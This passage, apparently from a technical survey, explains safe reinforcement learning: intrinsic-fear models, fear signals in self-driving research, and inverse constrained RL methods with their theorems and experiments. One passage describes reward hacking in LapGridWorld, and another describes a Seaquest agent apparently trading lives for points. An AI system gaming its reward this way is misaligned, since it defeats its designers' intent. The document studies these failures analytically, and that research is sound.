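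In the failed runs, Lipton and colleagues found that F had learned to signal danger for exactly the last five moves before a failure, by which point the pole had tilted too far to save. In the successful runs, F often returned values between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a gradual warning. After the researchers raised the radius to 20, agents with intrinsic fear did far better than ordinary DQNs.

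The fear radius must therefore be longer than the agent's recovery time, but if it is much too long, the algorithm labels harmless states as dangerous. The right value depends on how fast things happen in the environment, and Lipton and colleagues found it by examining runs that had already failed. Tuning a real robot this way would require crashing it repeatedly.

### Three Atari games

The remaining experiments used three Atari games, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary DQNs in all three. In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not collide with them, the agents with intrinsic fear also lost fewer lives.

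In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. An ordinary DQN that explored at random scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, but the agent with intrinsic fear learned to play. The fear penalty gave the agent something to learn from before it had ever crossed the road, so this result is more about learning speed than safety.

In Seaquest, where a submerged player shoots fish and must surface for oxygen, intrinsic fear raised reward substantially but left the catastrophe rate about the same as for the ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to exchange lives for points. This is plausible because, with a fear factor of 0.5 and a radius of 5, the total penalty for approaching a certain death is around three points, so an agent that can earn more than that by taking the risk has a reason to take it. Since enough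 reward can outweigh the penalty, intrinsic fear does not satisfy the definition of Saunders and colleagues, under which no reward can justify a catastrophe.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Changing an agent's target could make it worse at its task. Theorem 1 limits this damage. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and measures a policy by its average reward η on the same scale. Let π* be the best policy for the original task, and suppose that it visits danger states with probability at most ε. Let π̃ be the best policy once the fear penalty applies. Then

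η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The fear penalty lowers π*'s reward by at most λ on a fraction ε of its visits, so π*'s return under the penalty is at least η(π*) − λε. Since π̃ is the best policy under the penalty, its return is at least as high. Removing the penalty can't lower a policy's return, so π̃ also gets at least η(π*) − λε without it.

With a fear factor of 40 and a 0.001 chance of visiting danger states, the agent loses at most 40 × 0.001 = 0.04, on a scale where the maximum is 1. If the best policy visits danger states 2.5% of the time, the bound allows a loss of 1, so it guarantees nothing. The best policy in Adventure Seeker might well visit danger states that often, because the reward draws it towards the edge.

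This theorem bounds lost reward, but not the number of catastrophes during or after learning. The proof does imply that, if F marks danger states perfectly, π̃ spends no more time in them than π* does. That result applies to an ideal agent that has finished learning, and it still allows as many catastrophes as π* would risk.

A designer who wants to rule out trades like the one in Seaquest needs a lower limit on the penalty. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive one for self-driving cars in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. They assume that after some decisive error, a violation follows within H steps whatever the car does, and that the car may collect the maximum reward until the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, and ignoring the small term for fear itself, a car with H = 20 can collect 18.2 before the violation, so the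 penalty must exceed 22.3 to make every such route worse than every safe one. If H is 100, the penalty must exceed 173. The penalty needed for a guarantee therefore grows much larger as the gap between the error and the violation lengthens, and someone has to estimate H beforehand.

Theorem 2 deals with a fear model that makes mistakes. It bounds the average return the agent loses by planning with a learned F instead of a perfect one. Let N be the number of labelled states, let δ be the probability with which the guarantee may fail, and let VC be the VC dimension of the fear model, a measure of how many different patterns of labels it could fit. Leaving out constants, the bound is

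xA + (1 − x), where A = λ(VC + log(1/δ))/N and x = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan)

The agent may plan with a smaller discount factor, γ_plan, than the real one, which makes it look less far ahead and rely less on a faulty fear model. If the two discount factors are equal, x is 1 and the bound is A, which shrinks as labels accumulate. A smaller γ_plan improves the bound only when A is greater than 1, and the bound then allows a loss as large as all the available reward.

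The guarantee is also loose. The proof contains a constant of 3,200, so with λ = 40 and a VC dimension of 100, the agent would need at least 128 million labelled states to bring the loss below 0.1, whereas the agents on the hill needed 14 runs. Theorem 2 shows that errors in F shrink with enough data, but it doesn't explain why the method worked so quickly.

The bound also assumes that the labelled states resemble those the agent will visit, but each update to the fear model changes the agent's policy, which leads it to somewhat different states. The paper's appendix adds a term that grows with the difference between the states visited before and after an update. With λ = 40 and equal discount factors, moving 1% of the agent's visits to new states can add 0.8 to the bound. The term disappears only if the agent's behaviour stops changing.

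### What the person supplies

In Lipton and colleagues' experiments, the designers decided in advance what counted as a catastrophe and used the game's own signals to label each one, without anyone watching the agent.

The designers also chose the fear radius, based on their judgement of how much warning the agent needs, and the fear factor, which sets how many points a catastrophe is worth. The method relies on their knowledge that a good policy rarely goes near danger. The agent could not have learned these things from the labels, and the results on Cart-Pole and Seaquest show that they determined whether the method worked.

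The agent learns which states are dangerous only from its own failures, so its danger buffer is empty until the first catastrophe. A Cart-Pole agent that has only dropped the pole to the left has no examples of running off the screen. Lipton and colleagues object that an ordinary DQN in a self-driving car would have to hit pedestrians every so often to remember to avoid them. Intrinsic fear may prevent these repeated collisions, but the car would still have to hit a few pedestrians before it learned to avoid them.

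### Staged examples instead of real deaths

People mostly learn about deadly things from others, and Mahajan and Seymour point out that watching someone else's mistake is far safer than making it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent this way. They tested it in Sidewalk, a simulated walk to a goal beside a street. Entering the street ends the episode without negative reward, so the agent receives no signal that it did something wrong.

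To stage each danger example, the researchers placed an agent in a safe spot and made it approach the street within three moves. For each safe example, they had it move three times in other directions. They collected only 38 examples of each kind and trained a network with a memory to compare the agent's latest three images with the stored ones. When the resemblance to a danger example passed a threshold, the agent received a negative reward. The lower the threshold, the looser the resemblance that is penalized.

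The agents learned with PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps, and the results are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
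| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |
| Earlier method with a ready-made optimal policy | not given | 0.769 |

Fear at the low and middle thresholds kept the agents going 14 and 20 steps longer, with spreads of about 8 to 11 steps between runs, while the strictest threshold did worse than no fear. Almost none of the agents reached the goal, and episodes stopped well short of 150 steps on average, so many must still have ended in the street. Because the examples were staged, the agent didn't have to die to create labels, but it still died while learning to use them. Sanchez and colleagues blame the missing rewards partly on PPO's weak exploration, and they warn against using the method in critical infrastructure, where a badly set threshold could cause the agent to take risks.

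The agent whose fear was based on single images survived only half as long as the one without fear. Its network gave it a small negative reward at every step, wherever it was. Dying ended these penalties and carried none of its own, so the agent did best by ending the episode as soon as possible. Lipton and colleagues' target makes this less likely because it applies the full fear factor as a penalty at the fatal step.

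### How much fear is too much?

How strongly fear influences an agent's choices matters even when the signal is accurate. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with a separate memory for punishment that pushes them to withdraw from places where they have suffered pain. A weight between 0 and 1 sets this memory's influence on their choices. In a grid with painful squares and one rewarding goal, a weight of 0.5 reduced total pain over 1,000 episodes but made agents slower to reach the goal. At 0.9, they avoided so much that they wandered without finding the goal and kept getting hurt.

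The best compromise was a weight that started high and fell as outcomes became more predictable. It was nearly as safe as the fixed weight of 0.5 and much more efficient. Lipton and colleagues' experiments used the opposite schedule. A high starting weight worked for the simulated agents because they were born with a tendency to withdraw, while a fear model starts untrained. A fear model already trained on another agent's catastrophes could, in principle, also start with a high weight.

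### Labels from simulators and driving records

Research on self-driving cars now uses simulated catastrophes. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights and labels each stored episode by whether it ended in a collision. A model trained on these labels then predicts several steps ahead and combines the chance of a collision with its own uncertainty to produce a fear signal. One policy handles ordinary traffic under a limit on this signal, and another takes over for emergency braking.

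Rong and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. At a junction where a car suddenly turns in from the side, the ordinary policy on its own avoided collisions in 97.3% of episodes with the fear limit and 93.6% without it. At an easier junction, the figures were 97.8% and 96.7%. The fear limit helped more in the harder traffic, but these figures are averages of three rounds of 150 short episodes, and the training labels and the test both came from the simulator.

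They also criticise FNI-RL, an earlier system from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, for basing its fear on the current state alone, so that similar-looking scenes produce similar fear even when the other drivers are about to do different things. The same criticism applies to the fear model of Lipton and colleagues, which also scores states alone. NTU (2024) states that FNI-RL collided less often than other driving programs and outperformed human drivers at avoiding a car that suddenly cut in.

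Hu and colleagues took 500 short scenarios from recordings of real traffic and used a simulator to create more dangerous versions, for instance with a car cutting in. All the crashes happened in simulation. Their system, SAGE, calculates fear as a weighted sum of the predicted chance of a violation and the model's uncertainty. When fear passes a threshold, an expert takes control, and the car learns from what the expert does. The threshold drops in unfamiliar situations, so the expert steps in sooner.

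The cars were tested in 100 scenarios that they had not trained on. In the dangerous versions, they collided in 43.8% of drives with a standard method without fear, 29.0% with FNI-RL and 13.2% with SAGE. In normal traffic, the figures were 21.2%, 12.4% and 8.8%. Only SAGE had help from an expert (another trained policy) during training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of extra teaching. Hu and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety.

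Training a real wheeled robot on measured near misses avoided the need for crash labels. The cost function starts to rise when an obstacle comes within one metre and reaches its maximum at half a metre. After training, the robot reached its goal in all 20 trials of each of four tasks, two of them with moving obstacles. Near misses are much easier to collect than collisions, but this method works only for dangers that somebody already knows how to measure.

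## Can constraints be inferred from people who behave safely?

Demonstrations can reveal a danger that nobody has measured or even named. When the expert gave up reward by taking the upper bridge, for example, we could infer that the lower one was probably forbidden. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) automates this inference. It takes a reward function, a set of safe demonstrations, and a model or simulator of the environment that lacks the constraints, and returns the constraints that best explain why the demonstrators did not earn more reward.

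An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from behaviour. Inferring the reward and the constraints together is harder, because many combinations of the two explain the same demonstrations, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods therefore generally take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the behaviour.

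### How likely is a safe demonstration?

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated this as a question of probability. They used a standard model of a person who pursues reward imperfectly. A trajectory ξ is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its probability grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ respects the constraint set C, and 0 otherwise

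β measures how closely the person follows the reward. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they approach a perfect optimiser. Z(C), the sum of e^(βR) over every trajectory that C allows, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of their probabilities. If C forbids even one demonstration, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise, since the demonstrations' rewards are fixed, C affects the likelihood only through Z(C). Forbidding more trajectories shrinks Z(C) and raises the likelihood, so the best C rules out as much probability as possible without forbidding any demonstration.

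Suppose three routes lead to the same place and have rewards of 5, 4 and 1. An expert always takes the one with reward 4. With β = 1, the three routes contribute e⁵ ≈ 148.4, e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and e¹ ≈ 2.7 to Z.

| Forbidden routes | Z(C) | Probability of each demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 205.7 | 0.265 |
| The route that pays 1 | 203.0 | 0.269 |
| The route that pays 5 | 57.3 | 0.953 |
| Both | 54.6 | 1 |

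Without constraints, the model predicts that this expert will take the highest-reward route 72% of the time. Forbidding that route explains nearly all of the behaviour. Forbidding the route with a reward of 1 adds almost nothing to the explanation, because an expert who wants reward would rarely take it anyway.

The likelihood is still highest when both are forbidden. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the algorithm may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the likelihood is always highest when it forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations. The agent can then do only what it has already seen. The data cannot rule out this answer, so the designer has to supply the preference for few constraints.

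### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm builds the set one constraint at a time from simple candidates that each forbid one state, one action or one feature, such as a type of terrain. For each candidate, it calculates how often a person not bound by it would be expected to violate it. Among the candidates that no demonstration violates, it adds the one with the highest figure, then recalculates and repeats. They prove that after i rounds the set covers at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i such constraints would cover. That share is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%.

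The algorithm stops when another constraint would reduce the mismatch between expected and demonstrated behaviour by less than a threshold. It measures the mismatch by KL divergence, which in the three-route example equals −ln P for the demonstrated route. Forbidding the best-paid route reduces the divergence from 1.33 to 0.05, and forbidding the worst-paid route as well reduces it to 0. With Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids only the best-paid route.

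Suppose there are lions on both undemonstrated routes. The algorithm marks only one of them, so an agent as noisy as the model would take the other, the lowest-reward route, on about one trip in 21. If people made a hundred trips without using that route, this would be evidence that they were avoiding it, since the model predicts about five uses. But more demonstrations don't help, because the stopping rule uses the KL divergence, which depends on the proportions of the demonstrated routes and not on their number. A lower threshold would mark the second dangerous route, but would also forbid harmless routes that nobody happened to need.

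In Scobee and Sastry's first experiment, simulated travellers crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and shorter paths earned more reward. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly inferred a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because travellers heading right would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed.

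Their second experiment used 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. To get a reward function, the researchers first watched people cross the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle but did not mark all of its squares, since the ones it marked were enough to make walkers unlikely to reach the rest. It also wrongly forbade three squares of open floor. Scobee and Sastry note that a lower threshold might have completed the obstacle but led the algorithm to forbid more open floor.

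### Learning the constraints with a neural network

Checking every state and action is possible on a small grid but not for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of constraints with a neural network ζ(s, a), which should return a number near 1 for allowed state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. A trajectory's score, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps, so one step near 0 brings the product near 0.

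To train the network, they follow the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights θ:

∇L(θ) = (average of ∇log ζ(τ) over demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the learner's trajectories)

The first average raises the scores of what the expert did, and the second lowers the scores of what the learner does while pursuing the reward under the current constraints. The two cancel where the expert and learner behave alike, so training stops when they behave alike everywhere.

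In the three-route example, a learner with no constraints takes the routes with rewards of 5, 4 and 1 on about 72%, 27% and 1% of its trips, while the expert always takes the second. The first update lowers the score of the highest-reward route with a weight of 0.72 and that of the lowest-reward route with a weight of 0.01. The size of the update depends on how often the learner goes where the expert does not, so the neural version also learns little about dangers that offer no reward.

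Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the learner maximises reward while keeping the expected cost under the current network below a very small limit. Every action would break a limit of zero, because the network's output never quite reaches 1. In the second, the gradient above is used to update the network's weights. Retraining the learner after every update would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse trajectories from an earlier learner. They reweight each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one, and retrain the learner once the policies implied by the old and new networks differ too much.

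They also penalize scores below 1, which pushes the network toward the fewest constraints that explain the demonstrations. This penalty serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's threshold, and a designer also has to choose its strength.

The method works only if the learner breaks the constraints. The network learns that the lower bridge is off limits largely because the learner keeps going there and the expert does not. Going there is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have to do what the experts avoid in order to learn this way.

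### Experiments with laps and legged robots

In LapGridWorld, an agent drives around a rectangular track and earns 3 points each time it reaches a golden tile. The designers want it to complete laps, but an agent that repeatedly steps on and off one golden tile earns more than the expert, who drives laps. This is reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. The expert's lower score is evidence that a constraint forbids this behavior.

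The other two tasks involve simulated robots. HalfCheetah's state is described by 18 numbers and its actions by 6, and it earns reward for distance covered. Ant's state is described by 113 numbers and its actions by 8, and it earns reward for moving away from its starting point. Both can run backwards more easily than forwards, so Anwar and colleagues forbade every position below −3. They trained agents with ICRL and with two simpler methods. One was a plain classifier that learned to tell the expert's behaviour from that of an unconstrained agent. The other adapted GAIL, a well-known imitation method, by adding log ζ(s, a) to the reward, so the reward falls without limit as an action's score approaches 0.

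ICRL and the GAIL variant both reached the expert's level on all three tasks, while the classifier did much worse. These results alone give little reason to prefer ICRL to the GAIL variant.

The methods differed in a second test, in which Anwar and colleagues imposed the constraints learned from Ant on two new agents, a point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an Ant with two of its legs disabled. Only the agents with ICRL's constraints performed as well as the experts. The agents with constraints from the classifier and the GAIL variant never violated the true rule, but they earned less reward than an agent with no constraints. That agent didn't earn much either, because an episode ended as soon as an agent broke the rule. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the two simpler methods forbade too much.

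Those overcautious constraints would have scored perfectly on a count of violations alone. A robot that stands still never goes below −3 either, so any test of a learned constraint must also measure how well the agent does its task.

The constraint in these experiments was a single straight boundary that the reward pulled agents towards, which should be the easiest kind for the method to find. The demonstrators were trained agents, not people. How well a constraint works after a larger change of body or task depends partly on whether it describes the forbidden region or the robot's ability to stay out of it.

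### What the demonstrators must be like

This form of ICRL assumes that the reward is known, that the demonstrators nearly maximise it, that the constraints are hard (demonstrators never break them), and that each action has one certain outcome.

If the reward is wrong, the algorithm mistakes the expert's preferences for constraints. Suppose the expert in the three-route example finds the first route ugly and values it at 3 instead of 5. Even with no constraint, the expert would take the second route about 71% of the time. An algorithm that assigns the first route a reward of 5 will infer that the route is forbidden.

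Careless demonstrators cause a different error. With β = 0.1, reward has little effect on the expert's choices. Forbidding the highest-reward route then raises the probability of each demonstration from 0.35 to 0.57, a factor of 1.6. Forbidding the lowest-reward route as well raises it to 1, a factor of 1.7. Demonstrations from such a person therefore give no better evidence about a high-reward route than about a low-reward one.

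The algorithm cannot learn a hard constraint that even one demonstration violates. If one driver in a thousand crosses a solid line, the likelihood of the data under "never cross a solid line" is zero. Scobee and Sastry therefore need someone to pick out the successful demonstrations beforehand.

The assumption that outcomes are certain matters because the model treats a whole trajectory as something the demonstrator chose. Suppose one road gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chance and another always gives 6. Most people would sensibly take the second. A model that weights each outcome by its chance and by e^R, where R is the reward, gives the gamble a 96% probability, so the expert's caution looks like evidence that the first road is forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) avoids this by using maximum causal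 entropy, a version of the model in which people choose actions without knowing how chance will turn out. This lowers the probability of the gamble to 27%. The paper's algorithm also estimates how much risk the demonstrators tolerate, without adding to the computational complexity.

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues lets researchers test the remaining assumptions. Nobody knows the exact rules that human drivers follow, so the benchmark uses demonstrations from agents trained on constraints that the researchers set. It contains five simulated robot tasks with forbidden positions, small grid worlds, and driving tasks that use recordings of highway traffic, with limits on speed and distance to other cars. Researchers can include demonstrations that break the constraints, add random noise to the dynamics, or impose several constraints at once. The demonstrating agents are not guaranteed to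 be optimal, and ICRL agents outperformed them on some of the easier tasks.

Liu and colleagues also propose a method that replaces the single score for each state-action pair with a probability distribution over scores. The spread of the distribution shows how uncertain the score is, and the training objective pulls the distribution towards a prior that the designer chooses.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark nonetheless shares one premise with the methods it tests. For the robot tasks, they consider it reasonable to infer that a place is unsafe if no expert visits it. The three-route example shows that this inference holds only for places an expert would otherwise have had a reason to visit.

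### How many demonstrations are enough?

An inferred constraint can also be wrong because there are too few demonstrations. The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to infer a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

Let φ(τ) be the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory τ safe. A neural network compares τ with each demonstration and produces the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown fraction. The parameters work like counts of evidence for and against the trajectory's safety. The algorithm uses the value that φ(τ) exceeds with 90% probability, rather than the distribution's average.

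If eight comparisons suggest that a trajectory is safe and none suggest otherwise, the distribution is Beta(9, 1). Its average is 0.90, but the cautious value is 0.77. After 98 such comparisons, the average is 0.99 and the cautious value is 0.98. The algorithm therefore forbids more when it has little evidence and less as evidence accumulates.

Subramanian and colleagues use this to decide whether to collect more demonstrations. A strict constraint leaves the agent with a poor policy, so the user also states how much reward the agent should earn. If no policy reaches that level under the constraint, the user gathers more demonstrations and infers the constraint again. The method determines whether more demonstrations are needed, but not which situations to ask an expert about. The stated confidence also depends on the accuracy of the network's comparisons. If the network wrongly treats a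 dangerous trajectory as similar to the safe demonstrations, more demonstrations will increase its confidence in the mistake.

### When demonstrators want different things

People who obey the same rules often have different goals. Two drivers may respect the same speed limit while one wants the shortest route and the other the prettiest. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns shared constraints and separate preferences from the same unlabelled demonstrations.

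The algorithm starts with a guess at each group's preferences. It estimates the probability that each demonstration came from each group, adjusts the preferences to fit, and adds the forbidden state that most raises the likelihood of all the demonstrations together. It then repeats these steps. The reward no longer has to be known in full, but someone still has to list the features people might care about and specify the number of groups.

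Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm on small grids with grass, rocks, water and plain ground. Ten demonstrations came from a simulated expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several harmless tiles that neither expert had visited, the same mistake Scobee and Sastry's algorithm made on the open floor.

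On a five-by-five grid, its error in identifying constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' algorithm and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues'. If each tile counts as either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong tile out of 25, and 0.25 means about six.

Separating the two groups explains little of this gain. Over 50 runs of Shah and colleagues' algorithm, the average error was also 0.027 with a single group, compared with 0.023 with two, and results varied between runs by more than that difference. Both versions learn the reward weights from the demonstrations, whereas the two older methods take the reward as given. Learning the weights may therefore matter more than having several groups, though the grid is too small to be sure.

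### Learning from safe data alone

The learner in ICRL normally has to try forbidden actions, in a simulator or in reality. Offline versions learn from stored behaviour instead (2025 survey, cited in Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026). But the main earlier offline method, ICSDICE, still needs recordings of agents that may have broken the rules. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang and colleagues try to learn the constraint from safe demonstrations only.

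One method first trains a network on the demonstrations to predict what each action does. It then takes 24 steps from a demonstration, randomly changes the actions in 64 different ways, and uses the network to predict where each version would lead. It keeps the versions whose predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward after those steps, is higher than the expert's. An optimal expert would have chosen such a version if it were allowed, so it must break a constraint somewhere. The constraint network learns to give these imagined trajectories a high cost.

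The argument is the same as for the highest-reward route, except that the higher-reward alternatives exist only in the model. The proof requires a perfect expert and exact predictions. In tests on five simulated robot tasks, between 92% and 100% of the trajectories that the method kept contained a real violation. On one task, however, a quarter of the steps in these trajectories were allowed, and training still treated them as suspect.

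The demonstrations are the second source of information. Zhang and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are mathematical conditions for the best solution under constraints. If a small change to the expert's actions would raise the reward, the expert must be at a constraint that blocks the change. The network therefore learns to place its boundary where the expert passes up additional reward, and to give every demonstrated step a low cost.

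The table compares the share of stored steps that each version of the method would allow with the share that the true constraint allows. The stored steps come from agents that sometimes broke the rules.

| Robot and constraint | True constraint | Imagined trajectories only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, limit on joint movement | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
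| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, forbidden positions | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

When trained only on the imagined trajectories, the network forbids everything. Scobee and Sastry predicted this failure for maximizing likelihood without a preference for few constraints. A HalfCheetah agent trained under that constraint had no violations but earned a reward of −3, compared with 2,338 under the full method. When trained only on the KKT conditions, the network is too permissive on four of the five tasks. Using both comes closest to the true constraint overall, although the learned constraint is somewhat too strict on every task.

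Zhang and colleagues then trained agents to respect the learned constraints and counted violations per 1,000 steps. With a speed limit, the Ant agent averaged 2.8 violations, compared with 87.5 under the constraint from ICSDICE, and earned about 10% less reward. With the joint limit, Ant's violations fell from 82.3 to 15.3 and its reward rose slightly. Walker still averaged 74 violations. The method makes violations rarer, but it is still far from the zero catastrophes that a blocker achieved in Pong.

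In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. In the maze with a zigzag obstacle, a planner using the learned map spent 9% of its time in forbidden areas, against 21% with the ICSDICE map. Some of that time is due to the controller, which cuts across corners and spent 6% of its time in forbidden areas even with the true map.

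The robot tests also do not show a robot learning its whole task from safe behaviour. The constraint network was trained only on safe demonstrations, but the agents in the final test learned their policies from a mixture that included 200,000 steps from agents that might have broken the rules. Zhang and colleagues used this mixture to keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair.

The method also requires an accurate reward function, including how the reward changes with small changes in state and action. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward for HalfCheetah with a network trained to predict it, violations rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. Violations fell to 51 when they also trained the network to match the slope of the true reward, which requires already having the reward function.

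## Do learned constraints mark the catastrophe itself or the point of no return?

ICRL tries to recover the rule that a demonstrator obeys, such as "don't hit a tree". Qadri and colleagues showed that even a perfect algorithm with unlimited demonstrations instead recovers the backward reachable tube, whose edge is the point of no return. The tube depends on the demonstrator's dynamics, so the difference matters most when someone reuses the learned constraint on another machine.

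### Why safe demonstrations fit both rules

According to Lemma 4.1, two experts who want the same reward have the same best policies, even if one avoids the failure set F and the other avoids the whole tube around F.

A policy that never enters F can't enter the tube either, because from there it would be bound to enter F. The converse holds because the tube contains F. Both experts therefore choose from the same policies, and the same policies are best for both. A driver who never hits a tree is never speeding towards one two metres away, whether the driver's rule forbids that situation or only forbids the crash, so more safe demonstrations can't show which rule the driver follows.

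The proof requires the demonstrator to be safe under the worst possible wind and friction, because the tube is defined for that worst case. On a calm day, a lucky driver might pass through the tube without crashing. If the demonstrations include such drives, the algorithm will learn to treat those states as safe.

### One round of an ideal algorithm

Theorem 4.2 shows that a single round of an idealised ICRL algorithm finds the tube. The round starts with a learner that has no constraints and earns a bonus for behaving randomly. A classifier then learns to tell the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

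ĉ(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) are how often the learner and the expert visit s. If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 0.5%, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If the expert never goes there, the score is infinite, and the algorithm treats the state as forbidden.

The theorem assumes that random behaviour takes the learner to every state and the expert to every state outside the tube. By the lemma, the expert never enters the tube, so the score is infinite inside it and finite everywhere else. In practice, demonstrators don't visit every safe state and learners don't visit every state, so the formula gives four different results.

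| | The expert visits the state | The expert never visits it |
|---|---|---|
| The learner visits it | Finite score, so allowed | Infinite score, so forbidden |
| The learner never visits it | Score of minus infinity, so allowed | 0/0, so no score |

The learned constraint wrongly forbids a safe state if the learner visits it and the expert doesn't, which is how harmless floor squares became forbidden in the walking experiment. If neither the expert nor the learner visits a state, the theorem doesn't determine whether it is forbidden. A neural network will still produce a number for that state, but the number depends on how the network generalises from other states. Dangerous states that offer no reward are likely to be among those that neither visits.

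Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of several tasks make the assumption about the expert easier to meet. Together, drivers with different destinations cover more of the safe states than one driver does.

### A simulated car with strong or weak controls

Their experiment used a simulated car, described by its position and heading, that had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. By default it moved forwards at a speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5, and a less agile version by up to 0.7.

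These numbers determine how close each car can safely get to the obstacle. An agile car that faces the obstacle can reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it forwards. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance can push it into the obstacle when it is close. Its tube is therefore larger, although the obstacle is the same.

For each car, the researchers collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They ran the algorithm from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) on them. Like the neural version of ICRL, it alternates between training policies and updating the constraint, but for many tasks at once. To check the result, they calculated the true tubes with a numerical solver on a grid of eight million cells.

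The maps of the learned constraints resembled each car's true tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage, since each extra task requires training another agent. Their accuracy scores are harder to interpret because the chart's caption compares the learned region with the failure set, while the text uses the scores as evidence about the tube. The maps are therefore the main evidence, and they come from one simple system with one obstacle.

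The agile car's tube was hardly larger than the obstacle. Earlier studies mostly used agile simulated robots, and Qadri and colleagues think this gave the impression that ICRL recovers the failure set.

### A dry road and an icy one

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its braking rate. It needs 25 m to stop on a dry road, where it brakes at 8 m/s², and 100 m on ice, where it brakes at 2 m/s², but the failure set is the wall in both cases.

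A constraint learned from drivers on the dry road forbids being within 25 m of the wall at this speed. On ice, a car between 25 m and 100 m away cannot avoid hitting the wall, but the constraint still classifies those positions as safe. A car that starts braking only at the 25 m mark hits the wall at about 17 m/s.

Whether this happens depends on how the constraint is used. A program that only checks whether the current state is forbidden raises the alarm 75 m too late. A planner that accounts for the icy road also checks future states, so it starts braking 100 m away, the last point from which the car can stop before entering the forbidden region.

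Qadri and colleagues conclude that a planner is too cautious when it applies a constraint from a moderately agile machine to a less agile one. The braking example contradicts this, because the planner on ice starts braking at 100 m whether it has to avoid the wall or the dry-road region. More generally, the constraint adds no caution if, as they assume, the more agile machine's tube lies inside the less agile machine's. From any state outside its own tube, the less agile machine can stay outside it for good, and so can also stay out of the smaller tube.

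Transfer in the other direction does make the planner too cautious. A constraint learned on ice forbids being within 100 m of the wall at 20 m/s, so the car has to drive on a dry road as if it were on ice. If it starts 60 m away at that speed, it already violates the constraint and has no acceptable policy, even though it could stop with 35 m to spare.

Qadri and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to learn a constraint from each of several machines and forbid only the states that all of these constraints forbid. For the dry and icy roads, this still forbids the 25 m region, which is the dry-road tube, so the method gets only as close to the failure set as the most agile machine allows. The second is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. A rule that the distance to the wall must not fall below the stopping distance is correct on both roads, but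 applying it requires knowing how well the car can brake.

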